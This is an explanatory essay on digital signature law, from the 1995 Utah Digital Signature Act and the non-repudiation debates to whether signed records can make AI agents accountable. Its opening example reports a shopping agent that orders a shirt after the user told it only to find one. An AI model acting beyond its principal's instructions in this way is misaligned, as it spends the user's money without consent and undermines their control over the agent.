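# Digital signature law and accountability for AI agents

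## What a digital signature proves and what accountability needs

A digital signature is a value computed from a message and a secret number, the private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it. In law it is one kind of electronic signature, a category that also includes a typed name at the end of an email or a click on "I agree". Since about 2024, engineers have applied digital signatures to AI agents, which buy things, send messages or change files with little or no human review of each step. They hope signed records will show which agent acted and for whom, so that someone can be held responsible for any harm.

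Aashis Luitel describes a small case of this kind in Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). A user tells a shopping agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent finds one and orders it anyway. When the user disputes the charge, the retailer produces a record of an order that came through the user's account, the agent's provider a record of the instruction not to buy, and the payment service a record of the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none links the charge to the task the user set.

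Suppose the agent also signed the order with a private key that the provider had issued for this user's account, and the signature is valid. The user still says "I never wanted that", and the signature doesn't contradict this, because it links the key to the order without showing what the user told the agent to do. Similarly, a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a report from a US banking conference.

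### How a digital signature works

Alice, a customer, wants to send a shop the order BUY 1 SHIRT. Her software first makes a key pair, which is two mathematically linked keys. She keeps the private key secret and lets anyone have the public key. One common method is RSA. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US federal standard, approves RSA and two other methods. In RSA, the two keys share a large number, n. To show the steps with small numbers, this example uses 33 for n, 3 for the public key and 7 for the private key.

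A hash function turns a message of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a digest. A toy hash function could add up the letters in a message (A as 1, B as 2 and so on) and any digits, divide the total by 33 and keep the remainder. BUY 1 SHIRT adds up to 123, so its digest is 24.

To sign, Alice's software raises the digest to the power of the private key and again keeps the remainder after division by 33. $24^7$ is 4,586,471,424, which leaves a remainder of 18, and this is the signature. Alice sends it to the shop along with the order. Signing doesn't encrypt the order, so anyone who intercepts it can read it.

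To verify the signature, the shop hashes the order it received and gets 24. It then raises the signature to the power of the public key, and $18^3$ is 5,832, which also leaves a remainder of 24 when divided by the modulus. The two values match, so the check passes. If somebody had changed the order to BUY 2 SHIRTS in transit, the shop's digest would have been 11 and the check would have failed.

The toy example is easy to break. Anyone can factor 33 into 3 and 11 and work out the private key, and rearranging the letters of the order doesn't change the digest. A real n has hundreds of digits, and no known method can practically factor an n of the length now used. A real hash function makes it infeasible to find two messages with the same digest. NIST warns in the standard that large quantum computers would change this. According to NIST, the US government approved three more standards in August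 2024 for cryptography meant to withstand them.

So far the shop knows that someone with the private key that matches a certain public key signed this order, but not that the public key is Alice's. NIST observes that anyone with a working key pair could sign a message and claim that the President of the United States had signed it. Certificates address this problem. *Misplaced Priorities* (C. Bradford Biddle, 1996) explained the procedure to lawyers. Alice takes her public key and some proof of identity to a certification authority, a company or agency that checks identities. If satisfied, the authority signs a certificate stating that the public key belongs to Alice. The shop verifies the certificate with the authority's own public key, which may come with a certificate from a higher authority, and so on up to an authority that the shop already trusts.

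A certificate's value depends on how well each authority checked and whether it was entitled to issue certificates. Michael Roe's 1997 Cambridge dissertation, *Cryptography and Evidence*, describes an attack on software that verified every signature in a chain of certificates but did not check whether each signer was entitled to certify others. Anyone with an ordinary certificate could therefore pose as an authority and vouch for a false key.

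Keys also get stolen. When Alice finds that her private key is gone, she tells the authority, which revokes the certificate and adds it to a signed revocation list. Relying parties, those who act on a signature, such as the shop here, are supposed to consult the list. Suppose the thief takes the key on Monday, Alice notices on Wednesday, the authority publishes a new list on Thursday and the shop downloads it on Friday. An order that the thief signs on Tuesday passes every check. The outcome of a later dispute depends heavily on the sequence of events, and both sides may have a motive to lie about it. Alice could invent the theft to get out of an order she regrets. Roe points out that good physical security makes real thefts rare but doesn't make it harder to report a false one. A trusted third party can reduce the doubt, but not remove it, by countersigning each signature with the time it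 saw it.

### Six links from the signature to the money

In his 2007 talk *Does Bob Go to Jail?*, Ross Anderson made fun of a quarter-century of cryptography papers written as if verifying a signature would settle a court case. In these papers, the judge raises the signature to the right power, gets the hash of the message and sends Bob to jail. (This is the same calculation as in the shop example, where 18 to the power 3 leaves 24.) Anderson added that nobody knew whether this would actually work.

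A court, or anyone else who has to settle a disputed signature, has more to get through than the sum. The whole chain of proof has six links:

1. The signature verifies, so this key signed this message.
2. The key holder (the person or organisation to whom someone issued the key) used it, and nobody else did.
3. The key holder saw what the key was signing.
4. The key holder meant it or authorised it.
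5. The law therefore binds the key holder or makes them liable.
6. Someone actually makes good the loss.

Cryptography establishes only the first link. A certificate adds the key holder's name, which the second link requires, but it doesn't show who used the key. NIST makes a stronger claim, that once the verifier has the right assurances, a valid signature means that "the key pair owner really signed the message". That conclusion depends on the private key having stayed secret, and the standard leaves it to signatories to guard their keys.

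Roe's account is narrower and, on the evidence, better. A signing service provides evidence that something invoked it. Designers try to ensure that this happens only when a particular event occurs, such as Alice deciding to buy a shirt. If the design is sound, the signature is good evidence of her decision, but it is still fallible because mathematics cannot prove what a person did or agreed to.

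Each link can break while the earlier ones hold. Alice's brother picks up her phone and signs. Or she signs herself, but malicious software shows her an order for one shirt and hands an order for ten to the signing program. Or she reads the order for ten correctly and signs in the belief that she is saving a wish list. Or she means every word of it and is fifteen years old. Slaw's *The Myth of Non-Repudiation*, a 2012 column in a Canadian legal magazine, lists age, drunkenness, duress, mistake and illegality among the grounds on which people escape a document even after they admit that it came from them. And if the goods never arrive and a court orders a refund, the shop may have gone out of business. (Engineers use the word non-repudiation for evidence that a given key signed a given message; its promoters stretched it into a claim that the key holder cannot deny the act.)

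Attribution, the finding that an act was that of a particular person, organisation or agent, roughly corresponds to the second, third and fourth links. Accountability also needs the last two, since someone identifiable must answer for the act and be made to bear its consequences. Engineers often use "accountability" in a narrower sense. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on a Chinese national identity system for agents, describes an accountability chain that runs from an action to an agent and from the agent to a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. Such a chain identifies the principal but does not establish whether the principal owes anything or can pay.

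A victim can also be compensated without the wrongdoer being held accountable. In one of Roe's examples, a customer cheats a merchant, who shows the signed record to an insurance company. The insurer finds the record convincing and pays the merchant, and the customer may never know that the insurer exists.

### When the evidence runs out

Often nobody can show how a person's key came to sign a document. Suppose a lender holds a loan agreement that verifies under Alice's key, but Alice says she never signed it. The court must still decide the case, even if there was no witness and the phone used to sign is gone.

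The burden of proof is the duty to prove a disputed fact, and a party that fails to meet it loses on that point. In civil cases the usual standard is the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not. So when the evidence about who used the key is evenly balanced, the lender loses if it has to prove that Alice used it, but Alice loses if she has to prove that someone else did.

A presumption is a rule that treats a fact as proved unless the other side disproves it or raises enough doubt. Slaw explains that under Canadian regulations, when a document carries a "secure electronic signature", the law presumes that the person who appears to have signed it did sign it. Once the lender proves mathematically that Alice's key made the signature, the law therefore presumes that Alice signed, without further evidence. How much this helps the lender depends on what Alice must show to rebut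 the presumption. If it is strong, she must show that someone else probably signed, so she loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. If it is weak, she needs only enough evidence to raise doubt, perhaps a police report about the stolen phone, and the lender must then prove its case in the ordinary way.

A legislature can also choose how far along the chain a presumption reaches. It may presume only that Alice used the key, or also that she intended to be bound. Either presumption determines who loses when evidence is missing, without adding any evidence. This matters more for signatures than for most things, because a person in Alice's position has to prove something about an event at which, by her own account, she was not present.

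Roe makes a respectable case for such rules. He argues that a scheme can fix in advance who must put matters right when doubt remains, even if this causes some unfairness, because then at least one party always has the duty and nobody can escape it by lying. But he considers a scheme unsatisfactory if it frequently imposes duties unrelated to what happened. How frequently is too frequently is a question of policy, and so is how much evidence should be enough. A scheme can require stronger evidence where a wrong finding would do serious harm.

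### Being bound and owing damages

The fifth link, legal responsibility, can take two forms, and the amount owed depends on which one applies. Suppose Alice writes the PIN on her signing card and keeps the card in a desk drawer. Her lodger uses it to borrow $10,000, repayable with $2,000 in interest, and disappears with the money.

If the contract binds Alice, she is the borrower and owes $12,000 on the agreed dates. To hold her to the contract, the lender must show that she signed, that she authorised the lodger to sign for her, or that a rule of law treats the signature as hers even if she did neither.

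If the contract does not bind Alice, she may still owe damages for carelessness. The lender would have to show that she owed it a duty to look after the card, that she breached that duty and that this caused the loss. She would ordinarily owe the $10,000 the lender paid out, but not the profit it had hoped to make. Many legal systems reduce the damages if the lender was careless too. If a court put a quarter of the blame on the lender, Alice would pay $7,500.

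The denial "I never saw this loan" may therefore be a complete answer to the claim in contract, but it hardly answers the claim for carelessness, which concerns the PIN in the drawer. A party can defend itself against a claim of carelessness by showing that it made every check the security policy required, even if the signature later proves bad. Roe calls this defence justification. The lender can use it too. If it consulted the latest revocation list before paying out, it was not careless to trust the signature, but that does not make Alice a borrower.

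Both kinds of responsibility can arise from one event. In the case of the unwanted shirt, a court might hold that the user must pay the retailer and that the agent's provider must compensate the user for supplying an agent that did not follow its instructions.

### What an AI agent adds

An agent record is a cryptographically protected record of what an AI agent did, and sometimes of who authorised it. In *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026), for example, a receipt is a signed record of the agent's identifier, the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the result and the time. When Alice signs for herself, she both decides to sign and uses the key. When an agent signs, its principal gives an instruction, often in everyday language, and software interprets it, chooses a step and triggers the signature. Instead of asking only whether the key holder used the key, we then have to ask whether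 this agent took this step and whether the step fell within its principal's instructions. A signature can help answer the first question. To answer the second, someone must compare the step with reliable evidence of the instruction and its limits.

The formal definition of "agent nonrepudiation" in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) requires a record that fixes which agent acted, what went in and came out, and where the action came in the session, so that nobody can later deny or alter any of these undetected. It does not require a record of whether the agent had permission. Jing Zhang includes permission in *Right to History* (2026), asking how people can know what an agent did, prove it to third parties and verify that it stayed within authorised bounds. Permission can also be out of date. Luitel notes in Fortune that an access token,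 which lets an application into a user's account, may date from an approval given weeks earlier and still give access to the checkout today, when today's instruction is only to look.

An agent's actions also reflect more than one person's intentions. Roe observed in 1997 that even ordinary software merges the intent of the people who wrote it with that of the person who runs it, and that a signature cannot separate the two. AI agents involve a larger group. *AI Agents are not ready* counts trainers, hosts, application developers and users among those who jointly shape what an agent does, and argues that this breaks up the simple principal-agent pair that agency law assumes. The paper also points out that liability cannot deter the agent itself, so anyone who answers for the shirt will have to be one of the people or companies around the agent.

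## Utah writes non-repudiation into law, 1976–1996

Diffie and Hellman had legal disputes in mind when they invented the digital signature. In *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976), they expected computer networks to replace most business mail, but saw that a signed contract had no digital equivalent. The holder of a paper contract can take it to court. The electronic methods of the time could convince the recipient that a message was genuine, but not anyone else, because the recipient could have produced the same message.

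They called this the "threat of dispute" and gave the example of a stockbroker and a client. The broker might forge orders to cover up unauthorised trades, or the client might give an order, see that it will lose money and deny having given it. If both hold the same secret key, an outsider who sees a valid order can't tell which of them is lying. A digital signature solves this problem because the broker can check the client's signature but can't make one. It doesn't rule out forgery by a thief who has a copy of the client's key.

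Standards bodies then turned this property into a service called nonrepudiation. The *Digital Signature Tutorial*, a primer for lawyers from the mid-1990s, quotes a 1989 definition from ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations. Under that definition, a nonrepudiation service provides proof of the origin or delivery of data, which protects each side against "false denial" by the other. The tutorial restates this as evidence that prevents a person from "unilaterally modifying or terminating her legal obligations". This goes considerably further than the definition, because someone whose key was stolen may never have had an obligation, and her denial would be true. A footnote to the tutorial's sentence adds that the service provides only proof of facts.

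In November 1996 John Lowry, of the technology company BBN, wrote to an electronic payments mailing list that non-repudiation could be established technically and that the American Bar Association (ABA) was working on the legal side. Field (1996), one of the lawyers doing that work, disagreed, replying in *Question on non-repudiation* that there was "no absolute non-repudiation, as a legal matter" unless a statute created it. Even if biometrics ensured that only the customer could use an account, the customer could still plead coercion or legal incapacity. Field added that he would be most interested to hear of any country planning to bind people absolutely whenever someone used their private keys.

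### The American Bar Association's guidelines

Field was helping to draft the ABA's *Digital Signature Guidelines*, which were not legally binding. The ABA's Information Security Committee released a draft in October 1995 and the final version in August 1996. *A Law Student's Guide to the Future of Transactions Over the Internet* (Keefe, 1997) describes the Guidelines as a 99-page book on the duties of certification authorities, subscribers (the key holders named in certificates) and relying parties.

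The committee wanted to make electronic trade cheaper and more predictable. According to Jueneman (1999), in *Nonrepudiation and what to do about it*, companies that wanted legal certainty had to use private networks and negotiate a contract with each trading partner. His formula, N × (N − 1), gives 9,900 contracts for 100 companies, or 4,950 if one contract covers both directions. Case law didn't help much, because a letterhead, a telex or an ordinary email could count as a signature in some circumstances, so a company might find that a draft had bound it.

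The committee also had to consider who would pay when someone misused a key. Jueneman, a security architect at the software company Novell, listed the options. The most lenient was the US credit card rule, under which even a very careless customer loses at most $50. He objected that this would require a central system to record every use of a certificate. The harshest was strict liability, which major banks apply among themselves: a bank is liable for any transfer sent in its name, whatever the circumstances. Standards based on negligence and gross negligence fell between the two.

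Guideline 5.6 created a rebuttable presumption that a signature verified with a valid certificate belonged to the subscriber named in the certificate, so a subscriber who alleged forgery had the burden of proof. Jueneman justifies this by arguing that the subscriber usually knows much more than the relying party about how the key was protected. He treats the risk of loss as a separate question. *Misplaced Priorities* points out that the October 1995 draft was, in its own words, "intentionally silent" on how much care key holders owed.

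### The Utah Act

The Utah Digital Signature Act became law on 9 March 1995, before the Guidelines were published. Its drafters had worked with the ABA committee. According to Government Technology's *Digital Signature Law Inked*, the Act was meant to make digital signatures as binding as pen on paper. The legislature rewrote most of it in 1996, and the section numbers here are from that version. Utah Legislature's *S.B. 20*, which repealed the Act in 2006, lists the section on presumptions as a 1996 enactment.

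The Act made licences optional for certification authorities, but only certificates from licensed authorities brought its presumptions and limits on liability. To qualify, an authority needed competent staff, a trustworthy computer system and a "suitable guaranty", a bond or letter of credit to pay judgments against it (§ 46-3-201). It also had to be audited annually (§ 46-3-202). Before issuing a certificate, it had to confirm the applicant's identity and that the applicant rightfully held the matching private key (§ 46-3-302). The 1995 version had restricted licences to lawyers, financial institutions, title and escrow companies and certain public bodies, but the 1996 amendments dropped this restriction.

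A key holder who accepted a certificate took on a duty of reasonable care to keep control of the private key and prevent its disclosure to unauthorised people (§ 46-3-305). The duty ended when the certificate expired or on notice of its revocation. The Act set out the duties of certification authorities in detail, but gave almost no guidance on what reasonable care meant for someone who kept a key on a floppy disk. It let an authority hold a customer's key as a fiduciary, someone legally bound to act in the customer's interest. Minnesota copied much of the Act in 1997 but forbids that arrangement in Minnesota Statutes' *Control of Private Key* (2017).

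The drafters also published a commentary, partly to guide other states, in which they offered three alternative standards for key holders. One was strict liability, under which people would pay for any misuse of their keys, however carefully they had guarded them. Another was "diligence", and the third was negligence for consumers and diligence for everyone else. Alan Asay, the Act's principal drafter, had recommended strict liability to Utah's committee in August 1994.

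Under § 46-3-406, if a signature was verified using a valid certificate from a licensed authority, a Utah court had to presume that it was "the digital signature of the subscriber listed in that certificate". The court also had to presume that the signature "was affixed by the signer with the intention of signing the message", and that the recipient knew of no problem with the signer's right to the key.

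The drafters had written "that subscriber", which was changed late to "the signer". The difference could matter, because a thief who signs with a stolen key also intends to sign. Biddle assumed that the legislature had not meant to change the meaning. Minnesota's version, still in force as *Presumptions in Adjudicating Disputes; Liability Allocation* (Minnesota Statutes, 2023), has "that subscriber".

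According to the drafters' commentary, these presumptions only required a challenger to come forward with allegations and evidence. Biddle thought the burden was much heavier, because § 46-3-405 treated the certificate as an acknowledgment, the formal statement a notary makes when someone appears in person and confirms a signature. Utah law required "clear and convincing" evidence to defeat an acknowledgment, a higher standard than the balance of probabilities. FindLaw's *Public Key Infrastructures and “Digital Signature” Legislation* notes that a person could overcome the presumption that an ordinary paper signature was valid simply by denying it.

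### Limits for the authority but not the key holder

A certificate could state a recommended reliance limit, the most that the authority and the key holder advised anyone to risk on it (§ 46-3-309). George Danielson, Utah's digital signatures coordinator, told Government Technology that a local body shop might sell people a "$250 key" for catalogue shopping, while large national banks would do "the high-risk things for a high fee".

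An authority that certified the wrong person owed no more than the limit, and it never owed lost profits or punitive damages. It owed nothing for a forged signature if it had met the Act's material requirements. By contrast, the Act set no maximum on what a careless key holder might owe, even if a thief used a key with a $250 limit to sign for $10,000. But § 46-3-402 left the risk of forgery with recipients whose reliance was unreasonable, so the key holder could argue that it was unreasonable to trust such a key for $10,000.

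Victims of a large failure might not collect even what the authority owed them. Anyone who obtained an authority's private key could make unlimited false certificates. The 1995 version set the guaranty at the largest single reliance limit or 35% of all the limits combined, whichever was greater. An authority with 1,000 certificates of $10,000 each would have needed a guaranty of $3.5 million against limits totalling $10 million. The 1996 version left the amount to regulators. Biddle expected authorities to set themselves up as companies with few assets beyond the guaranty. If a court then found an authority negligent, it might award damages that the authority could never pay.

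### A stolen key and a $10,000 check

The drafters illustrated the rules with a thief named Irving, who steals a floppy disk from a woman named Susan. In Biddle's version, Irving instead releases a computer virus that copies Susan's private key when she uses it. He signs a $10,000 electronic check on her account, sends the money to an anonymous account and disappears. Susan revokes her certificate as soon as she learns of the fraud. Cedric, the certification authority, has followed all the rules.

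Under the Act, Susan would have to prove that she didn't sign the check, or it would count as hers. If she proved this, the result would depend on whether she had taken reasonable care of the key, and the Act didn't specify whether failing to keep out a virus was careless. Biddle believed that Susan would also have to prove that she had been careful. This is less clear than he suggested, because § 46-3-406 contained no presumption that a key holder was careless, and a court might have made the bank prove that she was.

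The federal rule for electronic transfers, which resembles the credit card rule, would limit her loss to $50 if she reported the theft promptly, and the bank would have the burden of proof. If the bank has paid the check and can't get the money back, the losses, excluding legal costs, are as follows.

| Rule and findings | Susan loses | Bank loses | Cedric loses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Utah Act: Susan can't prove forgery | $10,000 | $0 | $0 |
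| Utah Act: forgery, and Susan was careless | $10,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Utah Act: forgery, and Susan took reasonable care | $0 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Federal rule: forgery, reported promptly | $50 | $9,950 | $0 |

Biddle thought the federal rule would probably override the Utah Act in this case, because it involves a consumer, a financial institution and an electronic transfer. The ABA committee maintained in its draft that a private key was not an "access device" under that rule. Biddle argued more convincingly that a disk or smart card containing a key would qualify, since the federal definition covers any "card, code, or other means of access" to a consumer's account. If Irving had instead signed a contract to buy a $10,000 car from a dealer, the federal rule would not have applied and Susan could have relied only on the Utah Act.

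### Why the drafters put the risk on key holders

The drafters had good reasons for protecting relying parties. A seller who has never met Susan can't find out how she stores her key. If sellers had to absorb the loss whenever a customer said "that wasn't me", they would have little reason to accept digital signatures from strangers, and businesses would still need the contracts and private networks. The drafters' commentary also notes that people can't stop a forger from imitating their handwriting, but they can usually prevent the most likely kind of digital forgery by keeping their keys safe. FindLaw adds that a key holder who is never liable may not bother to protect the key. The drafters justified the limits that protected certification authorities by arguing that uncertain legal risk was one of the main obstacles to entering the business.

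The scheme was also voluntary. Jueneman called Biddle's article a polemic and argued that a grandmother who never wanted to be bound by a digital signature did not have to apply for a licensed certificate. But by 1999 he took the worry about consumers seriously enough to propose that signing software warn people and record their consent to each document. He also proposed that certificates include a marker showing whether the holder was willing to be legally bound.

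The argument about prevention works better for the disk in Susan's purse than for the virus, because she can lock up a disk but can't inspect the software that generates her key. In September 1995 two graduate students at Berkeley found a flaw in the encryption of Netscape's web browser that let them read supposedly secure messages in seconds, and users could have done nothing about it. The drafters' case for certainty also has a gap, because the seller's claim against a key holder who proves forgery depends on "reasonable care", which the Act left to the courts to interpret.

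### Cards, notaries and telephone fraud

Biddle compared the Act with three existing ways of dealing with fraud. He did not think the credit card rule should simply replace it, because people whose losses were limited to $50 might become careless with their keys or even fake a theft. Card companies can also set credit limits and spread the cost of fraud across fees and interest, whereas a certification authority earns nothing from each signature and can't control how often or for how much a customer signs. But he objected that the drafters had ignored the federal policy of protecting consumers, and he expected people to avoid a system that exposed them to unlimited losses.

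A notary sees the person and the document together and confirms that the person acknowledges signing it. A certification authority generally sees the person once, and the customer can then sign any number of documents that the authority never sees. The Act treated all of these documents as acknowledged. It did not copy the rule that a notary must prove he or she took proper care once a victim proves that the signature was forged.

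Biddle found the closest match in telephone toll fraud, in which hackers broke into an organisation's private switchboard and made long-distance calls at its expense. The organisation was strictly liable for the calls, on the theory that it was best placed to secure its own equipment. AT&T sued the San Ysidro Health Center, a non-profit serving low-income patients near the Mexican border, over $82,000 in fraudulent calls. Another company lost $300,000 to toll fraud. Monthly calls on one of its toll-free numbers had jumped from 100 to more than 10,000, but AT&T did not alert it, and the company found out from the bill. AT&T could have noticed the pattern, and the switchboard's manufacturer could have built in better security, but neither had much reason to, because the customer paid. Biddle saw the same problem with signing software. The Utah Act formally required negligence, but he argued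 that it amounted to strict liability for people who couldn't afford a technical court case.

His alternative drew on a 1992 toll-fraud bill that Congress never passed. Suppliers would have to warn key holders of the risks and explain how to protect their keys. An arbitrator with technical expertise would hear disputes and divide the loss by fault among the key holder, the certification authority, the operator of the certificate database and the makers of the hardware and software. If nobody was at fault, the relying party would bear the loss, because it could have telephoned the supposed signer before risking a large sum. Certification authorities would have to carry insurance against the theft of their own keys, perhaps from a temporary state pool until a private market developed.

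Biddle suggested capping what consumers who ignored clear instructions would pay, either at a flat amount of perhaps $1,000 or at $500 for ordinary negligence, $2,500 for gross negligence and $5,000 for recklessness, with no limit for intentional wrongs. Under the tiered caps, Susan would pay $500 of the $10,000 if she had been ordinarily negligent. The bank would bear the other $9,500 unless someone else, such as the maker of faulty software, shared the blame. She would still have to show that she had not made the signature, although by a lower standard than clear and convincing evidence. A key holder who could show no trace of the virus could therefore lose under Biddle's plan as well. It is unclear whether his caps would help, since they apply to carelessness and not to a signature that the arbitrator believes is genuine.

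By April 1996, according to Biddle, at least nine other states had passed or actively considered digital signature laws, and the bills in five of them directly followed the Utah Act. One member of the ABA committee told him that most members thought such legislation "simply unnecessary", and the committee never issued its planned model act. The states that went ahead had no experience of how the presumptions would work at trial. Scoville (1999), in *Clear Signatures, Obscure Signs*, still found no court ruling on the validity of a cryptographically signed message.

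## Security researchers question the link between key and intent, 1996 onward

While lawyers waited for a test case, security researchers asked how a signature could verify when the key holder had never knowingly signed anything. They mostly accepted the mathematics but doubted the computers and people using it. *Digital Signature Legislation*, a set of lecture slides, points out that an ink signature implies that the signer was present and at least saw the document, whereas a digital signature implies only that "something, somewhere performed a mathematical operation on some data".

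Ellison and Schneier (2000), in *Ten Risks of PKI*, blamed vendors for part of the confusion. (PKI, or public-key infrastructure, is the system of certificates and certification authorities.) They said the vendors had borrowed "non-repudiation" from academic cryptographers, given it a legal meaning and lobbied for laws that adopted that meaning. They wrote that in Utah and Washington State, the holder of a certified key was responsible for anything signed with it, even if a virus made the signature. This overstates the Utah Act, which let key holders rebut the presumption, though that right is of little use without evidence.

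### How a valid signature can mislead

Even checking a signature requires a computer that nobody has tampered with. The shop's software keeps a list of trusted certification authorities. Ellison and Schneier note that an attacker who adds a public key to that list can issue a certificate in Alice's name that matches the real one except for the key. The shop's check then passes, although nobody used Alice's key. The shop also can't tell from a certificate for "John Robinson" which John Robinson it is dealing with.

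If the certificate is sound, a thief needs Alice's own key, which in 2000 was usually in a file on an ordinary computer. McCullagh and Caelli (2000), in *Non-repudiation in the digital environment*, describe how a virus could steal it. The virus arrives in a Word document, searches the disk for a file with a well-known name and sends a copy to the thief. It then mails itself to five people in the address book, removes the traces from the sent-mail folder and deletes itself. Renaming the file might not help, because keys look more random than text or programs. An intruder can scan the disk for unusually random data and search it for n, the large number that the public and private keys share. Alice would still have her key, so she might not notice the theft until a lender demanded repayment.

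Malicious software can also misuse a key without stealing it. Roe points out that a program that can't read a key may still be able to call the function that signs with it, and so submit any document for signing.

Malicious code can also wait until Alice wants to sign something, then replace her order for one shirt with an order for ten. This works because she sees a picture of a document on her screen, while the signing function receives a hash, which people can't interpret. A similar mismatch can occur without an attacker. A contract with a field that updates itself may show one price on the day of signing and another a month later, although the signed file is the same.

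*Signature Stripping* (McCullagh, Caelli and Little, 2001) explains that signing a paper document generally binds people even if they didn't read it. But reading more carefully wouldn't have helped Alice, because her computer never showed her the document it signed.

People can also see the right document without realising that they are signing it. McCullagh and colleagues note that an autograph is not a legal signature, because the person writing it doesn't intend to be bound. In the lecture slides, a hypothetical programmer tries to design a window that makes the signer's intention clear. The first version warns users that they are about to make a binding agreement and has an "OK" button, so a lawyer can argue that the client was only acknowledging a warning. The next has a "Sign" button where people expect "Cancel", and the client says she was trying to cancel. After two more versions,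 the programmer learns that he must also preserve the window and the click as evidence, and he gives up.

Finally, people lend their keys. In a medical practice that the slides describe, the first person to arrive logs on and everyone else uses that person's key for the rest of the day. Nurses know the doctors' keys, and the practice expects them to use them, because treating patients matters more than security. Similarly, the owner of a small business might give her accountant her signing card and PIN so that he can file her tax returns. If he also signs a loan, both signatures are valid, although she authorised only the tax returns. (Courts have since had to decide who pays when someone misuses a shared electronic ID.)

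### A witness at the signing and a check afterwards

McCullagh, a lawyer, and Caelli, a computer scientist, argued that non-repudiation had two incompatible meanings, one legal and one technical. In law, people can always repudiate a signature by claiming that it is a forgery, or that it is genuine but someone obtained it by fraud or undue influence. If they claim forgery, the relying party must prove that the signature is genuine. Some technical definitions require only evidence of origin that any third party can check, but others describe evidence that nobody can later refute. In 1998 an expert group advising the Australian government defined non-repudiation as a property that "prevents an individual or entity from denying" an action.

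McCullagh and Caelli feared that such definitions would shift the burden of proof to the alleged signer or abolish the right to deny a signature. The Australian group didn't go that far, and it rejected Article 13 of the UNCITRAL Model Law, a United Nations template for national laws. McCullagh and Caelli read that article as requiring the alleged signer to prove that a signature was forged.

Their main argument concerned timing. A witness to a paper signature is present when it happens, and can later testify about who held the pen, which document was on the table and whether anyone was making threats. Someone who verifies a digital signature does so afterwards, perhaps years later and on another continent, and learns only which key made it. The certification authority can't testify about the circumstances either, because it wasn't at the signing.

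They concluded that neither way of allocating the burden of proof works unless people sign on a trustworthy device. If Alice has to prove that she didn't sign, she must find traces of a virus that may have deleted itself. If the lender has to prove that she did, it needs evidence from a computer it has never seen. They argued that with a trusted device, the burden could stay with the relying party, as it does for paper signatures. They wanted the device to meet at least level E3 on a European scale of security evaluation, which requires independent evaluators to examine the source code.

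This conclusion is sound if the aim is to find out what happened. But a legislature may have good reasons, even without evidence, to put the burden on the side that can better prevent fraud or absorb the loss. McCullagh and Caelli also idealised paper when they called it an "absolute trusted system". Many paper contracts have no witness, and a dishonest party can replace a page that nobody initialled.

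Roe points out that the parties to a dispute may not have been involved in the event, although cryptographers tend to assume that one of them is lying. Two companies may argue, for example, about a contract negotiated by employees who have since left. Or a third person may have deceived both sides. If a virus signed the loan, Alice and the lender can both be telling the truth, and a useful system of evidence would have to be able to show this.

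### The non-repudiation bit

Engineers had meanwhile put non-repudiation into the certificate itself. X.509, the standard certificate format, includes a row of bits that show what the key is for. A 1999 internet standard based on X.509 defined one of these bits, nonRepudiation, as marking keys for a service that protects against a signer "falsely denying some action".

The bit was useful for separating logins from document signatures. Many systems log people in by using their key to sign a random number. In a badly designed system, a dishonest server could send the hash of a contract instead, and the user would sign the contract while trying to log in. Using separate keys for logging in and signing documents, each marked with a different bit, reduces this risk.

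According to Slaw, some designers thought that turning on the bit would signify an intention to be bound by the signature. But an authority issues the certificate before the key holder has seen most of the documents she will sign, so the bit can't record her intent about those documents. Slaw imagines her replying that she didn't create the bit, or didn't know her machine would create it. By 2008 X.509 had renamed the bit contentCommitment. The new name no longer implies anything about denials, but the bit still can't show that anyone committed to a particular document.

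In *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (RFC 4949), a reference for writers of internet standards, Shirey (2007) separated two ideas that the term "non-repudiation" had merged. "Technical non-repudiation" is the assurance that a signature which verifies with a public key must have come from the matching private key. "Legal non-repudiation" refers to how well someone can establish who possessed or controlled that private key. Shirey adds that a non-repudiation service produces and stores evidence for use in a dispute, but doesn't prevent anyone from repudiating a message.

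This was much weaker than the sales pitch, but "legal non-repudiation" is still a misleading name. Proof that Alice controlled her key doesn't show that she saw the right document or meant to sign it. Slaw also lists defences such as mental incapacity and consumer protection laws that invalidate the deal. In Slaw's view, we can say that nobody could repudiate a document only after a court has held that it binds the signer. The current international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information security — Non-repudiation* (2020), is also narrower than the 1989 definition, because it restricts non-repudiation to a particular application with a clearly defined security policy and legal environment.

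### What secure hardware can fix

The natural reply to the researchers is to put the key in a smart card, which can generate a key pair internally and never release the private key. When the holder enters her PIN, the computer sends the card a hash and the card returns a signature. A virus that copies files can't copy the key, and a thief has to take the card itself, which its owner is likely to notice. This greatly strengthens the second link in the chain of proof, that only the key holder used the key.

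But the computer still chooses what to send to the card. Ellison and Schneier asked whether an infected computer could get a secure device to sign something its owner didn't intend, and an ordinary smart card has no way to prevent this. The single sign-on systems they describe add to the risk for the sake of convenience. A worker inserts a card and enters a PIN in the morning, and the card stays unlocked all day, so anyone passing can use it when the worker goes to the washroom. Asking for the PIN before every signature would stop the passer-by, but not malicious software that swaps the hash just as the worker is about to sign.

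Roe's solution is to give the protected device its own display and means of confirmation. The user has to be able to tell that the display comes from the device, and the device has to verify that the answer comes from the user. McCullagh and Caelli pointed to a working example in Australian shops, where a secure PIN pad sat beside an ordinary cash register that nobody had to trust. A separate display strengthens the third link, that the key holder saw what the key was signing. It works much better for a payment, which fits on a small screen as an amount and a name, than for a forty-page loan agreement.

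A device could also keep better evidence. Roe suggests that it add the time and the requesting program's name to each signature, and keep a compact record of everything it has signed. Alice could then compare this record with a list held by a notary and spot any signature she didn't recognise. But as Roe acknowledges, she could have altered her own system to record the wrong program, so the record might not convince anyone else.

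The following table compares the protection that each arrangement offers.

| Problem | Key in a file | Smart card | Device with its own screen and keypad |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the key | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Malicious software requests a signature | Weak | Partial | Strong |
| The computer shows one document and submits another | None | None | Strong for short documents |
| The holder lends the device and PIN | None | None | None |
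| The holder signs under duress or by mistake | None | None | None |

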